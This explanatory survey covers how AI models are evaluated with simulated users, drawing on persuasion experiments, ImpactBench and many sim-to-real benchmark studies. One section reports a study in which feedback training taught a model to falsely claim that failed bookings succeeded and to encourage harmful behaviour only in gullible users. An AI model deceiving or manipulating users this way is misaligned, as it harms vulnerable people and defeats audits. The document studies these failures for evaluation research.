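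Anthropic has noticed that Claude models often mistake harmful situations in real use for tests, so a real message from someone in crisis might look like a test to the assistant. An audit may still predict the assistant's behaviour correctly if both conversations seem like tests to it and it reacts the same way in each. The usual comparison with everyday chats can't detect this, because a judge can label the more alarming transcript as the test without noticing anything artificial about it. Anthropic therefore added real chats involving misuse and vulnerable users to one of its comparison sets.

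### Learning which users to mislead

Audits examine a finished assistant, but simulated users can also show how training might lead an assistant to mislead people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a developer trains a model on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had trained to be safe. Other models played the users and rated its replies, and the researchers repeatedly retrained it on the best- and worst-rated conversations.

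In one of the four settings, which resembles the flight example, a user asks for a booking, the assistant's booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted the failure. After training, the assistant often claimed that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in that weather.

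In another setting, users discussed problems such as drug use as they might with a therapist. At first, all of them rewarded the assistant for encouraging what they wanted to do, and it learned to encourage them. The researchers then made only 2% of users reward this behaviour and gave those users backgrounds suggesting that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The assistant still learned to encourage them, while it gave the other 98% appropriate advice. This happened even when the model wasn't told that these users were gullible.

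Targeting of this kind is easy to miss. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a random sample of 100 simulated users would include two vulnerable users on average, with a 13% chance of including none. The assistant trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training. To find the problem, an auditor has to simulate the users the assistant has learned to target, and an outside auditor may not know who they are.

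The obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing in ordinary safety training data did little to stop the harmful encouragement, even when it made up three quarters of the data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but the assistant then learned to discourage users from booking, which is harder to spot.

The experiment shows that training can produce targeted deception if some users reward it, but not how many real users would. Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users' feedback and accept that it doesn't represent real feedback in every setting. They argue that a small minority of users who reward deception would be enough, which makes the simulation's realism less important. The experiment also doesn't show that anyone would have relapsed or cancelled a trip because of what the assistant wrote. Williams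 and colleagues didn't test real users because repeatedly releasing the model would have been expensive and possibly unethical. They point instead to a study by Wen and colleagues, in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead the people rating their answers to factual and programming questions.

### A measured change in people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the kind of experiment the second claim requires, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation, and rated it again. A program randomly assigned them to a language model that tried to persuade them, a person who did the same, or a neutral chat on another topic. They weren't told whether their partner was human.

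| Persuader | Shift in agreement compared with the neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen crowd workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best crowd workers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| Language models | About 13 points |

The neutral chat matters because people's ratings may change just from answering the same question twice. Because people are randomly assigned to the groups, the difference between the groups comes from the conversation, apart from the effects of chance and people dropping out.

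In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat, talking with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the first three experiments a median of ten months later. Among those who replied, the models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also found no remaining effect on a new decision to donate after about four and a half months. A test that ended with the conversation would have missed this decline.

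Participants were also poor at noticing false statements. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' impression that the persuader had lied or made things up. This supports using a separate judge in tests for deception.

These experiments measured what models can do when told to persuade, mostly on ordinary political questions and with people who had signed up for a study. They don't show whether an assistant would try to change a user's mind without being told to, though an audit could test this. They also don't measure serious harm, which researchers mostly can't ethically try to cause.

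### From behaviour to harm

A benchmark can test an assistant for behaviour that other research has linked to harm. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes an attempt at this with 809 behaviours, 460 beneficial and 349 harmful. Clinicians, teachers and other experts can propose a behaviour if they justify it with empirical evidence or established knowledge in their field. Others came from existing benchmarks.

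For each behaviour, a language model writes three situations, each with a teenage and an adult version. A simulated user talks to the assistant while pursuing a hidden aim, such as getting it to do a student's thinking for them. The user raises certain points at set turns and improvises in between, so that every assistant faces the same critical moments. A judge decides whether the behaviour occurred. Testing ten models on all six versions for each behaviour produces 48,540 conversations.

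The models showed the beneficial behaviours in 68.7% of tests and avoided the harmful ones in 53.1%. In emotional conversations, they almost always encouraged the user to keep talking, avoiding this only 1.7% of the time. Some failures took several turns to appear. In one conversation, a model first asked for a student's own ideas but later supplied a thesis, an outline and a complete essay.

Experts rated 81.4% of the sampled conversations as realistic. An outside panel's majority verdict matched the judge's in 83.3% of cases, although panel members often disagreed about what counted as a given behaviour. These checks support the benchmark's account of how the assistants behaved, but they don't test whether the behaviour hurts anyone. An invitation to keep talking, for example, might help one lonely teenager but make another more dependent. MIT Media Lab acknowledges that its scores come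 from deliberate stress tests, so they don't estimate how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use or measure its effects on users.

Researchers could count the checkable claims in simulated conversations to estimate how persuasive a new assistant might be. Across 13 groups of persuaders and models in the persuasion experiments, the average number of such claims in a conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in how far people's views moved. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the models write short messages at human speed, the number of claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and the models became no more persuasive than the coached debaters. But this experiment also changed the length and speed of the messages, so it doesn't establish that making fewer claims reduced the models' persuasiveness. The pattern also comes from arguments about policy, and it may not hold for an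 assistant that wins over a lonely user with affection.

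## How closely do simulated users match real ones?

Experts rated ImpactBench's conversations as realistic based on how they read. A simulated traveller could write like a real one and still accept the 120-dollar upgrade far more often than real travellers do. Researchers have used four standards to decide whether a simulator is good enough, and a simulator can meet one and fail another.

| Standard | What the simulator has to do | How it could still mislead |
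|---|---|---|
| Passing as human | Write conversations that a judge can't tell from real ones | It sounds like a traveller but agrees to everything |
| Matching behaviour | Do things, such as complain or give a booking number, as often as people do | It differs in something nobody counted, such as giving up a false belief too easily |
| Matching scores | Give an assistant the score it would get with people | Errors on easy and hard tasks cancel out |
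| Preserving the order of assistants | Give the higher score to the assistant that does better with people | The order is right, but both assistants look much better than they are |

In the notation used for the sim-to-real gap, simulated users match real users' scores for an assistant $A$ if $V(A, S) \approx V(A, H)$. To preserve the order of assistants, they only need to satisfy $V(A_1, S) > V(A_2, S)$ whenever $V(A_1, H) > V(A_2, H)$. A study that uses only one assistant can't test the order.

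### Passing as a person

For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations between 107 crowd workers and nine assistants. The workers got help with a mathematics problem or wrote a document, such as an email or a blog post. GPT-4o then simulated the same workers. The researchers showed a judge one real and one simulated conversation and asked which contained the real user. As with the realism win rate for audits, the ideal result is 50%.

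The judge was also GPT-4o, so a result near 50% could mean that the simulator was realistic or that the judge was poor at spotting its own style. Without information about the person it was playing, GPT-4o wrote long, polite messages that explained its reasoning in full, and it had trouble making grammatical mistakes and avoiding formal mathematical notation. Adding a few typing errors might fool the judge without making the simulated student any more likely to misunderstand an explanation.

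### Putting people into τ-bench

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues counted what people and simulators did in the same situation. They gave τ-bench's customer instructions to 451 people in the United States, who talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.2. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, producing 495 conversations. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers.

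For each behaviour, they compared the simulator's rate, $s$, with people's rate, $p$:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{2\min(s, p)}{s + p} \times 100$$

When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its messages contained a polite word such as "please" or "sorry", compared with 15.3% of people's messages. The overlap is $2 \times 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3) \times 100 \approx 48$. The table shows the overlap for other published GPT-4o rates, calculated with the same formula.

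| Share of messages that | People | GPT-4o | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contain a polite word | 15.3% | 49.0% | 48 |
| Have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% | 7 |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% | 67 |
| Change approach | 8.4% | 19.1% | 61 |

The formula depends only on the ratio of the two rates. A behaviour with rates of 1% and 2% gets the same overlap as one with rates of 40% and 80%, although the second difference would change far more conversations. The formula also compares only averages. If 15% of real customers are polite in every message and the rest never are, a simulator in which every customer is polite in 15% of messages would still get an overlap of 100.

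In the transcripts, these differences affect the assistant's work. When the assistant asked for a name and postcode in a task about returning an air purifier, one participant wrote only "Daiki Johnson 80273", and the return took eight messages. GPT-4o, simulating the user, answered in full sentences, volunteered that it had no order number, and finished in three messages. UserLM, a smaller model trained on real users' messages, averaged 4.8 names, numbers or other identifiers per message, compared with 2.6 for people.

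People were also blunter when something went wrong. After the assistant brought up the wrong reservation, one participant just repeated that it was the wrong one. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, apologised, asked for help and moved on to another request. In general, people used more accusing language, while simulators more often tried a different approach.

This last comparison is less certain than it looks, because the researchers counted words in all messages, not only in those that followed an error. The word "instead" counts as a change of approach even when a customer just wants a red suitcase instead of a black one. The difference in style is better supported, because a separate program for detecting formal language classed 70% of a simulator's messages as formal, compared with 52% of people's.

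Zhou and colleagues built an index from 0 to 100 that averages four behaviour scores, a score for how closely the simulator's ratings of the assistant matched people's, and another for how closely the success rates matched. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. More capable models did not reliably score higher. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, and the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 61.7.

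Describing the differences to a simulator did not remove them. On 50 of the tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% that people produced on those tasks. But uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%, and signs of emotion became rarer. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The trial was small and tested only one prompt, so a better one might exist, but it shows that correcting one behaviour can make others less realistic.

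### The same average, different conversations

Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, compared the full distributions of real and simulated user behaviour, which average rates don't capture. Their framework, realsim, starts from about 1,000 public conversations between people and chatbots in 16 subject areas, from job applications to mental health. A model summarised what each person was trying to do, and seven simulators then talked to GPT-4o-mini about the same tasks. The researchers compared the real and simulated conversations on eight dimensions, including the users' intentions, feedback, emotions, apparent knowledge and spelling.

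For categories such as types of feedback, the measure was the total variation distance, $\frac{1}{2}\sum_c |s_c - p_c|$, where $s_c$ and $p_c$ are the shares of category $c$ among simulated and real users. This is the share of simulated cases that would have to change category to match the real distribution. For feedback, the distance was 45.4% when GPT-4o-mini played "a human user" and 6.7% for UserLM. The simulated users generally gave much more praise than real ones.

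For counts, the distance between simulated and real users is how far the simulated values would have to move on average to reproduce the real ones. GPT-5.2, playing a persona written for the task, averaged 7.01 messages per conversation, the same as real users. The distance was still 1.23 messages, because the simulated conversations did not vary in length as the real ones did. With this tailored persona, GPT-5.2 wrote 2,102 words per conversation, compared with 659 with a generic persona and 150 for real users. The tailored persona, which gave it more background, also made it reveal personal details less realistically.

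UserLM came closest to real users overall, but the comparison favoured it. Its developers had trained it on WildChat, the source of some of the test conversations. Liu and colleagues also followed the developers' advice to reject any UserLM message shorter than 3 words or longer than 25, which kept its messages brief. On τ-bench, UserLM scored 62.0 on the index, well below DeepSeek-V3.1, and sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent. A simulator that writes like people in open conversation may be poor at playing someone with detailed instructions.

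The real users had talked to different assistants from the simulated ones, so some of the simulators' extra praise may reflect better answers from GPT-4o-mini. The study also did not measure whether any assistant's score changed, so its warning that simulators may make assistants look too good is an inference from the simulators' behaviour.

### Success rates that agree by accident

In the τ-bench study, the assistant completed 63.6% of tasks with real participants. It completed more with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%, but fewer with the four models trained to imitate people or users. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower rates to these models' trouble following complicated instructions rather than to greater realism, since their behaviour was not especially realistic.

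An overall success rate can also match for the wrong reasons. Both τ-bench studies therefore use a calibration error, which divides tasks into groups by difficulty and averages the gaps:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b w_b\,|s_b - p_b|$$

Here $w_b$ is the share of tasks or conversations in group $b$, and $s_b$ and $p_b$ are the assistant's success rates with simulated and real users. In this invented example, both overall success rates are 55%:

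| Tasks | Share | Simulated | People | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.25 | 90% | 80% | 10 | 2.5 |
| Middling | 0.50 | 60% | 50% | 10 | 5.0 |
| Hard | 0.25 | 10% | 40% | 30 | 7.5 |
| All | 1.00 | 55% | 55% | 0 | 15.0 |

The calibration error is 15 points because the absolute values stop the errors on easy and hard tasks from cancelling.

Seshadri and colleagues recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and each person attempted four of 18 retail tasks with GPT-4o as the assistant. The assistant succeeded 50.0% of the time with simulated customers and 50.6% of the time with American speakers of Standard American English, but the calibration error for those speakers was 11.7 points. With speakers of African American Vernacular English, success fell to 39.4% and the calibration error rose to 20.3 points.

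The difference in success remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. However, they recruited only White participants for the first group and only Black ones for the second, so they couldn't separate the effect of dialect from other possible differences between the groups. Among people aged 18 to 34, the calibration errors were 15.6 for Kenya, 17.6 for Nigeria and 18.9 for India, compared with 13.0 for speakers of Standard American English. Differences in success between the countries were not statistically significant.

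In the same study, the assistant succeeded 67.0% of the time across all 115 retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. Sonnet 4.5 may have been better at the role, or it may have seen the benchmark during training.

### Five runs are not enough to sort a task

Seshadri and colleagues report that simulations underestimate success on the hardest tasks and overestimate it on moderately difficult ones. They measured difficulty by running each task five times, with GPT-4o as both customer and assistant, and chose three tasks for each possible number of successes. American participants succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks with no simulated successes, and 39.0% of the time on tasks with three simulated successes out of five (60%).

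Part of the first gap comes from the sorting. An assistant that succeeds on a task 20% of the time in simulation will fail five times in a row with probability $0.8^5 \approx 33\%$. Some tasks in the hardest group were therefore probably just unlucky, and would have done better in another five simulated runs. Suppose that every underlying success rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely beforehand. After $k$ successes in $n$ runs, the expected rate is then

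$$\frac{k + 1}{n + 2}$$

The expected rate is $1/7$, or 14%, for the hardest tasks and $4/7$, or 57%, for those with three successes. Under this assumption, sorting explains about 14 of the 31 points on the hardest tasks, but only 3 of the 21 points on those with three successes. With only three tasks in each group, chance typically shifts these expected rates by another 7 points for the hardest tasks and 10 for the others. The remaining gaps are about twice that size, so they are probably real, though the evidence is not strong.

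Noise affects the overall calibration error more, because every random gap adds to it. If success rates were spread evenly as before, even a simulator that matched people perfectly would have a calibration error of about 11 points in this design, nearly the 11.7 reported for speakers of Standard American English. Noise can't easily explain why the error was so much higher for speakers of African American Vernacular English, since both groups were compared with the same simulated results. The 11-point difference between the two groups' success rates doesn't depend on the grouping by difficulty.

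The same noise also weakens the study's finding that task difficulty is sensitive to the prompt. When the researchers told the simulated customers to be less polite and repeated the five runs, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level. But under the same assumption, repeating the runs with the original prompt would also move about 11 tasks.

Zhou and colleagues largely avoided this problem by sorting tasks by their average success across all 31 simulators. They also found a calibration error of 8.1 points between different groups of people, which a simulator could hardly be expected to beat. GPT-4o came close, at 9.6, and Gemini 2.5 Flash came closer, at 8.6, but Gemini scored only 61.9 on the overall index. GPT-5.1 reacted to errors much as people did but had a calibration error of 17.2, so a simulator can evidently match people's behaviour without matching their scores.

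### Who decides what counts as success?

All these success rates come from τ-bench's automatic reward, and participants often disagreed with it. They judged 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0 to be successful, and 33% of those with a reward of 1 to be unsuccessful or only partly successful.

Some of this disagreement is about what success means. If the rules forbid a refund and the assistant explains this correctly, it earns the full reward, but the customer leaves without a refund. Zhou and colleagues gave participants a separate answer option for such cases, and 81% of the conversations where they chose it had a reward of 1. In other cases, a participant may have missed a mistake. For example, someone who asked for the cheapest lamp may be happy with a slightly more expensive one, because only the database shows that a cheaper one was available. The benchmark also contains known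 errors, so the reward can also be wrong.

Participants make mistakes in their roles too. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and attributed 62% of the failures to the participant alone and 24% to the assistant alone. With simulated customers, they attributed 40% to the customer alone. A participant who misreads the instructions may ask for the wrong item, and the conversation then fails even if the assistant provides it. Real customers can also be unclear, but they don't have to memorise what they want from a page of instructions. The lower success rate with people therefore overstates, by an unknown amount, how badly assistants serve actual customers.

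Simulated users' ratings also match real ones poorly. After people had talked with an assistant, GPT-5.1 rated the assistant in their place. Its ratings were 1.11 points higher than theirs on a three-point scale for how human the assistant seemed, and 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale for willingness to use it again. It was slightly stricter in judging whether the task had succeeded.

### Patients who leave out their symptoms

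The largest of these studies concerns medical advice. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 British adults one or two of ten scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to name possible medical conditions and decide what to do, on a scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, and collected 600 responses per group.

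| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

People who weren't assigned a model had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people who were. The two groups were about equally good at choosing what to do.

The transcripts show that information was lost when participants described the scenario to the models and again when they gave their final answers. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with at least 90% of the time when they received the whole scenario. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and more symptoms came up later in only seven of those 16. Participants then often left a correct suggestion out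 of their final answer. They had some reason to be selective, because only 34% of the conditions the models suggested were correct.

Small differences in wording could also greatly change the model's advice. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. The model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They selected 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In 56 of 60 comparisons, the models scored higher on these questions than people had scored when using the models, and the two sets of scores were largely uncorrelated. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while people using it scored below 20%.

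Simulated patients were little better at predicting the results with real participants. The researchers replaced each participant with a language model instructed to act as a patient. The assistants got better results with these patients than with people. The simulated results did not vary as people's did and correlated only weakly with them. Simulated customers on τ-bench describe their problems more completely than people do. If the simulated patients did the same with their symptoms, that would explain the better results.

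The three assistants are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants were also imagining their symptoms, and someone in pain may describe them differently. Neither limitation explains the simulated patients' misleading results, since they played the same scenarios with the same assistants. But the study tested only patients created by a prompt, and a more carefully designed simulator might have done better.

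### Choosing the better assistant

A researcher who only wants to pick the better of two assistants could accept inflated scores, but few of these studies tested whether simulated users rank assistants the same way real users do.

| Study | Passing as human | Matching behaviour | Matching scores | Order of assistants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dou and colleagues | Yes, with a model as judge | Model's ratings of similarity | Whether students reached the right answer | Indirectly, from ratings of nine assistants |
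| Zhou and colleagues | No | Four groups of behaviours | One assistant | No |
| Seshadri and colleagues | No | Politeness, questions and errors | One assistant | No |
| Liu and colleagues | No | Eight dimensions | No | No |
| Bean and colleagues | No | No | Three assistants | Indirectly, across assistants and scenarios |

Zhou and colleagues repeated their simulations with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the assistant, and the order of five simulators stayed largely the same. They had no human conversations with that assistant, so this result doesn't show whether the simulators would have ranked the two assistants correctly.

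Dou and colleagues report the most favourable results. GPT-4o read each real conversation and wrote a profile of what the user seemed to know or want and how they wrote. It then played that user in a conversation with the same assistant, and a language model rated the assistant from 1 to 10, as the real user had done. The researchers divided the conversations into 27 groups, one for each assistant at each level of difficulty or with each type of document, and calculated the rank correlation between the groups' average ratings from people and from simulations.

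| Task | Without a detailed profile | With the best profile |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics tutoring | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Writing documents | 0.55 | 0.70 |

The human study cost about $10,000, and the simulations cost less than 3% of that. A high correlation with human ratings is easier to achieve than a matching success rate, because the correlation stays the same even if the simulation rates every assistant two points too high.

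The profiles may have made the task easier still. If a poor tutor left a student confused, the profile could describe the student as struggling with the subject. The simulated student would then struggle too, and the tutor would get a low rating partly because of information carried over from the original conversation. The simulator trained on frustrated customers had the same fault. No such profile exists for an assistant that nobody has used, and one taken from a conversation with another assistant might predict less well.

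The 27 groups also differ in both the difficulty of the mathematics and the quality of the tutor. If people and simulators both give lower ratings when the mathematics is harder, the correlation will rise even if the simulator can't tell a good tutor from a bad one. When two people wrote about the same topic with the same assistant, their ratings of the assistant differed by more than one point in 42% of cases, so even a perfect simulator of one person would often disagree with another person.

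In the writing task, people gave similar ratings to seven of the assistants and lower ratings to the two from Microsoft's Phi-3 family. A simulator could get much of its correlation with these ratings by rating those two lower, which would be little help to someone choosing among the other seven.

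## Can simulated humans be made more realistic?

Most simulated users are assistant models, such as GPT-4o, that a researcher has prompted to play a user. Developers train these models to give complete, polite and well-organised answers, but the researcher asks them to play, for example, a traveller who writes in fragments and doesn't think to mention when she booked.

In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) tested how far language models keep their assistant habits when they play the user. In one test, a simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it didn't know and asked the user for the answer. A person who needed help wouldn't have known either, but GPT-4o, playing the user, answered its own question 61% of the time. In another test, the assistant couldn't answer and suggested a different topic, and GPT-4o abandoned its original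 question 29% of the time. Answering whatever is asked and going along with suggestions are useful habits in an assistant, but a user with a specific request, such as a traveller who wants a Friday seat, has to insist on it.

### Do stronger models simulate people better?

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, tested 45 models on questions from 20 existing datasets, including moral dilemmas, economic choices and opinion surveys. For each question, the model had to predict how a group of people, such as American crowd workers, had divided between the answers. The score compares the prediction with a guess that splits people equally:

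$$S = 100 \times \frac{d_{\text{equal}} - d_{\text{model}}}{d_{\text{equal}}}$$

Here $d_{\text{model}}$ is the total variation distance between the model's prediction and people's answers, which is the share of answers that would have to change for the two to match. $d_{\text{equal}}$ is the same distance for the equal split. If 80% of people would divert a runaway train and the model predicts 65%, its error is half that of a 50-50 guess, so it scores 50.

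The best model at publication, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80, and nine models did worse than the equal split. Hu and colleagues call this fidelity "meaningful but modest". Within each model family, larger models generally scored higher, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now several generations old, so current models may well do better. Giving models more time to reason made no meaningful difference.

Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, had mixed effects across 13 models compared before and after it. Tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed, but lowered them on the questions that divided people most. Assistant training favours one best answer, which describes a divided population poorly. The researchers estimate that better instruction-following added 6.46 points overall, while a narrower spread of answers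 subtracted 1.74.

The scoring formula exaggerates this drop. If people split 60-40 and a model predicts 90-10, the model scores -200, because a 50-50 guess would have been almost right. But the formula uses the same 50-50 baseline before and after tuning, so it can't explain why the tuned version does worse.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* seems to contradict the finding about size. On τ-bench, more capable models did not reliably behave more like people, except within the GPT family. Naous and colleagues likewise found that GPT-4o beat the smaller GPT-4o-mini on only two of six tests of how well a model plays a user.

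These studies measured different things. SimBench tests how well a model predicts groups' answers to set questions, which requires knowledge about people. τ-bench tests behaviour in a conversation, where a customer may write three words, leave out an order number or lose patience. A model can know how people think without being able to act like them. Even within SimBench, instruction-tuned models did much better when they stated percentages for a group than when researchers used the probabilities the models assigned to their own answers. A strong model might correctly estimate how many travellers believe that basic economy tickets are never refundable, yet play every one of them as someone who drops the belief at the first hint that it is wrong.

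The studies also used different measures of general ability. Across eight models, SimBench scores correlated more strongly with scores on a test of broad knowledge (0.94) than with ratings from Chatbot Arena (0.71), where people vote between anonymous models. The τ-bench study used the Chatbot Arena ratings.

### Learning from the user's side of the chat

If assistant training causes the problem, a researcher can train a model for the other role. Naous and colleagues started with WildChat and removed near-duplicates, which left 384,336 conversations. They trained models on about 90% of these to predict each message the user wrote. In the notation used for the conversation loop, training adjusts the simulator's parameters $\phi$ to maximise

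$$\sum_t \log P_\phi(u_t \mid g, u_1, a_1, \dots, u_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

The logs don't include the user's goal $g$, so GPT-4o generated a short summary of it from each conversation. Researchers need this summary to steer the simulator towards a task, but it leaves out details so that the simulator doesn't just recite them. A marker after the last exchange teaches the simulator when users stop.

The researchers measured the result by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options a model has for the next word or piece of a word. On a separate collection of 8,011 conversations, their larger model, UserLM-8b, had a perplexity of 7.4 for users' messages, compared with 20.8 for the best assistant they tested. They trained it from a raw text predictor. When they started instead from the assistant version of the same model, perplexity was 27.3, so assistant habits were hard to train away.

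| Test | GPT-4o | UserLM-8b | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words across opening messages | 74% | 95% | 94% |
| Overlap with the wording of the goal summary | 7.7% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Ending where real users ended (0 to 100) | 1 | 64 | |
| AI detector's confidence that a person wrote it | 3% | 80% | 90% |
| Staying in the user's role | 39% | 94% | |
| Sticking to the original goal | 71% | 95% | |

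GPT-4o, acting as the assistant, also scored lower on 65 mathematics and programming tasks when UserLM-8b played the user (57.4%) than when GPT-4o did (74.6%). Naous and colleagues consider the lower score more realistic, but their study did not test people on these tasks. UserLM-8b conveyed about 76% of the information in the task, compared with 85% for GPT-4o, and added demands of its own far more often (43.8% against 1.1%). Real users also leave out information and add demands to some extent. Without human results, we can't tell whether the assistant scored lower because UserLM-8b behaved realistically or because it misstated the problems.

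ChatBench does have human results for the same tasks. Chang and colleagues used the conversations about 237 questions to train GPT-4o as a simulated user, then tested it on 159 others. It learned to reproduce the participant's next message or submitted answer, including wrong answers. The table shows how well three methods predicted people's accuracy on the new questions.

| Method | Correlation, GPT-4o as assistant | Correlation, Llama-3.1-8b as assistant | Average error, in percentage points |
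|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant alone, answering freely | 0.49 | 0.61 | 20 and 20 |
| Simulated user before training | 0.41 | 0.39 | 19 and 23 |
| Simulated user after training | 0.63 | 0.65 | 15 and 17 |

Training raised the correlations by 22 and 26 points. Before training, the simulated user rarely reproduced human mistakes and got far too many questions right every time. Its correlations were also lower than those of a test with no user, and with Llama-3.1-8b even the trained version was only slightly better than that test. A researcher who can't train a simulator might do as well here by leaving the user out.

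### Better instructions or different weights?

Training a simulator takes data and computing power that better instructions might make unnecessary. In *AutoSim*, Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer (2026) compared the two approaches for simulating people who use a search engine by chatting with it. By default, their simulated searcher wrote 37.5 words per message, while real searchers wrote 12.8.

The researchers trained a classifier to tell real messages from simulated ones and measured its success by AUC, the probability that it rates a random simulated message as more likely to be simulated than a random real one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. With the default simulator, the AUC was 0.88. The researchers tried telling the simulator to be brief, having a program repeatedly revise its instructions, and showing it examples of real messages. None of these changes brought the AUC below 0.84. With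 the examples, the average message length was 12.3 words, almost the same as in real messages, but the AUC rose to 0.94.

They then trained a small model on real searchers' messages, which lowered the AUC to 0.45. In further rounds, the model wrote several candidate messages and trained on those the detection program picked as the most human-looking. The AUC stayed between 0.42 and 0.50, so the initial training on real messages had already produced nearly all of the improvement.

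The difference affected the evaluation. On 116 turns from a later year's collection, the researchers ran searches with the real searcher's message and each simulator's message, and scored the results from 0 to 1. Real searchers' messages averaged 0.02, the default simulator's 0.15 and the trained simulator's 0.03. A company that required at least 0.05 would have approved the search engine based on the default simulator's score. Searches with real messages returned nothing relevant on 86% of the turns. On those turns, the default simulator's messages returned something relevant 57% of the time and the trained simulator's 14%. A simulator told to write short messages still scored 0.09 too high.

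The ranking of the search engines stayed the same whichever simulator wrote the messages, because it was based on a separate model's judgments of how relevant the results were. On an easier set of 41 turns, no simulator showed a detectable bias.

Zerhoudi and colleagues also asked three people to read whole dialogues and pick out the real user. They picked correctly in 28 to 30 of 30 trials against the default simulator, but in only 4 to 11 against the trained one. Guessing would give about 15. The person who was right only four times almost certainly noticed some difference between the two but mistook the simulator for the human. The organisers of a search competition wrote the "real" messages, so realism here means resemblance to that particular group of writers.

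### Learning why people write what they write

A model that imitates wording can copy a person's emojis and sarcasm while taking the opposite side of the argument. *HumanLM* tries to prevent this by training a simulator on six things behind a reply: belief, goal, value, stance, emotion and way of communicating. During training, the simulator describes one of these for a particular person, for instance "empathy towards victims". A language model scores the description against what the person wrote, and the score serves as the reward. The simulator also earns a reward for full replies that make the same points as the person's real reply.

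The paper tests this on 216,000 responses by 26,000 people, including news comments, book reviews and emails. On average, the simulator's score for matching real responses was 16.3% higher than the best alternative's. The gain was smallest, at 4.3%, for chats with assistants, where the simulator scored 6.08 out of 100 and the best alternative scored 5.83.

In a study with 111 participants, each person wrote a reply to a Reddit post about a personal problem and compared it with three simulated replies. HumanLM's reply received the highest similarity rating 41.4% of the time, compared with 30.6% and 27.9% for the other two. The paper gives two different figures, 55.9% and 68.6%, for the share of participants who found HumanLM's reply mostly similar or nearly identical to their own, so the comparison between simulators is more reliable. The study tested only a single written opinion, and a simulator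 that predicts someone's stance on a family quarrel may still imitate them poorly in a conversation where an assistant refuses to change their flight.

The beliefs and feelings in HumanLM's training are also guesses that a model makes from a finished reply. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, use a dataset called ThoughtTrace, in which people reported why they sent each message and what they thought of the assistant's answer. Their simulator learns in three stages:

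1. It learns to predict the user's next message in real chats, as UserLM does.
2. It learns to write a private thought before each message, using the thoughts people reported.
3. It practises a range of simulation tasks for rewards. In one of them, it contacts customer support while showing one of 13 behaviours taken from ThoughtTrace, such as judging answers by a standard it hasn't mentioned, adding requirements bit by bit or refusing to clarify.

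In the customer-support task, the reward depends on whether the behaviour appears, comes at a sensible moment, sounds natural and fits the facts of the case. The simulator loses reward if it announces the behaviour instead of showing it.

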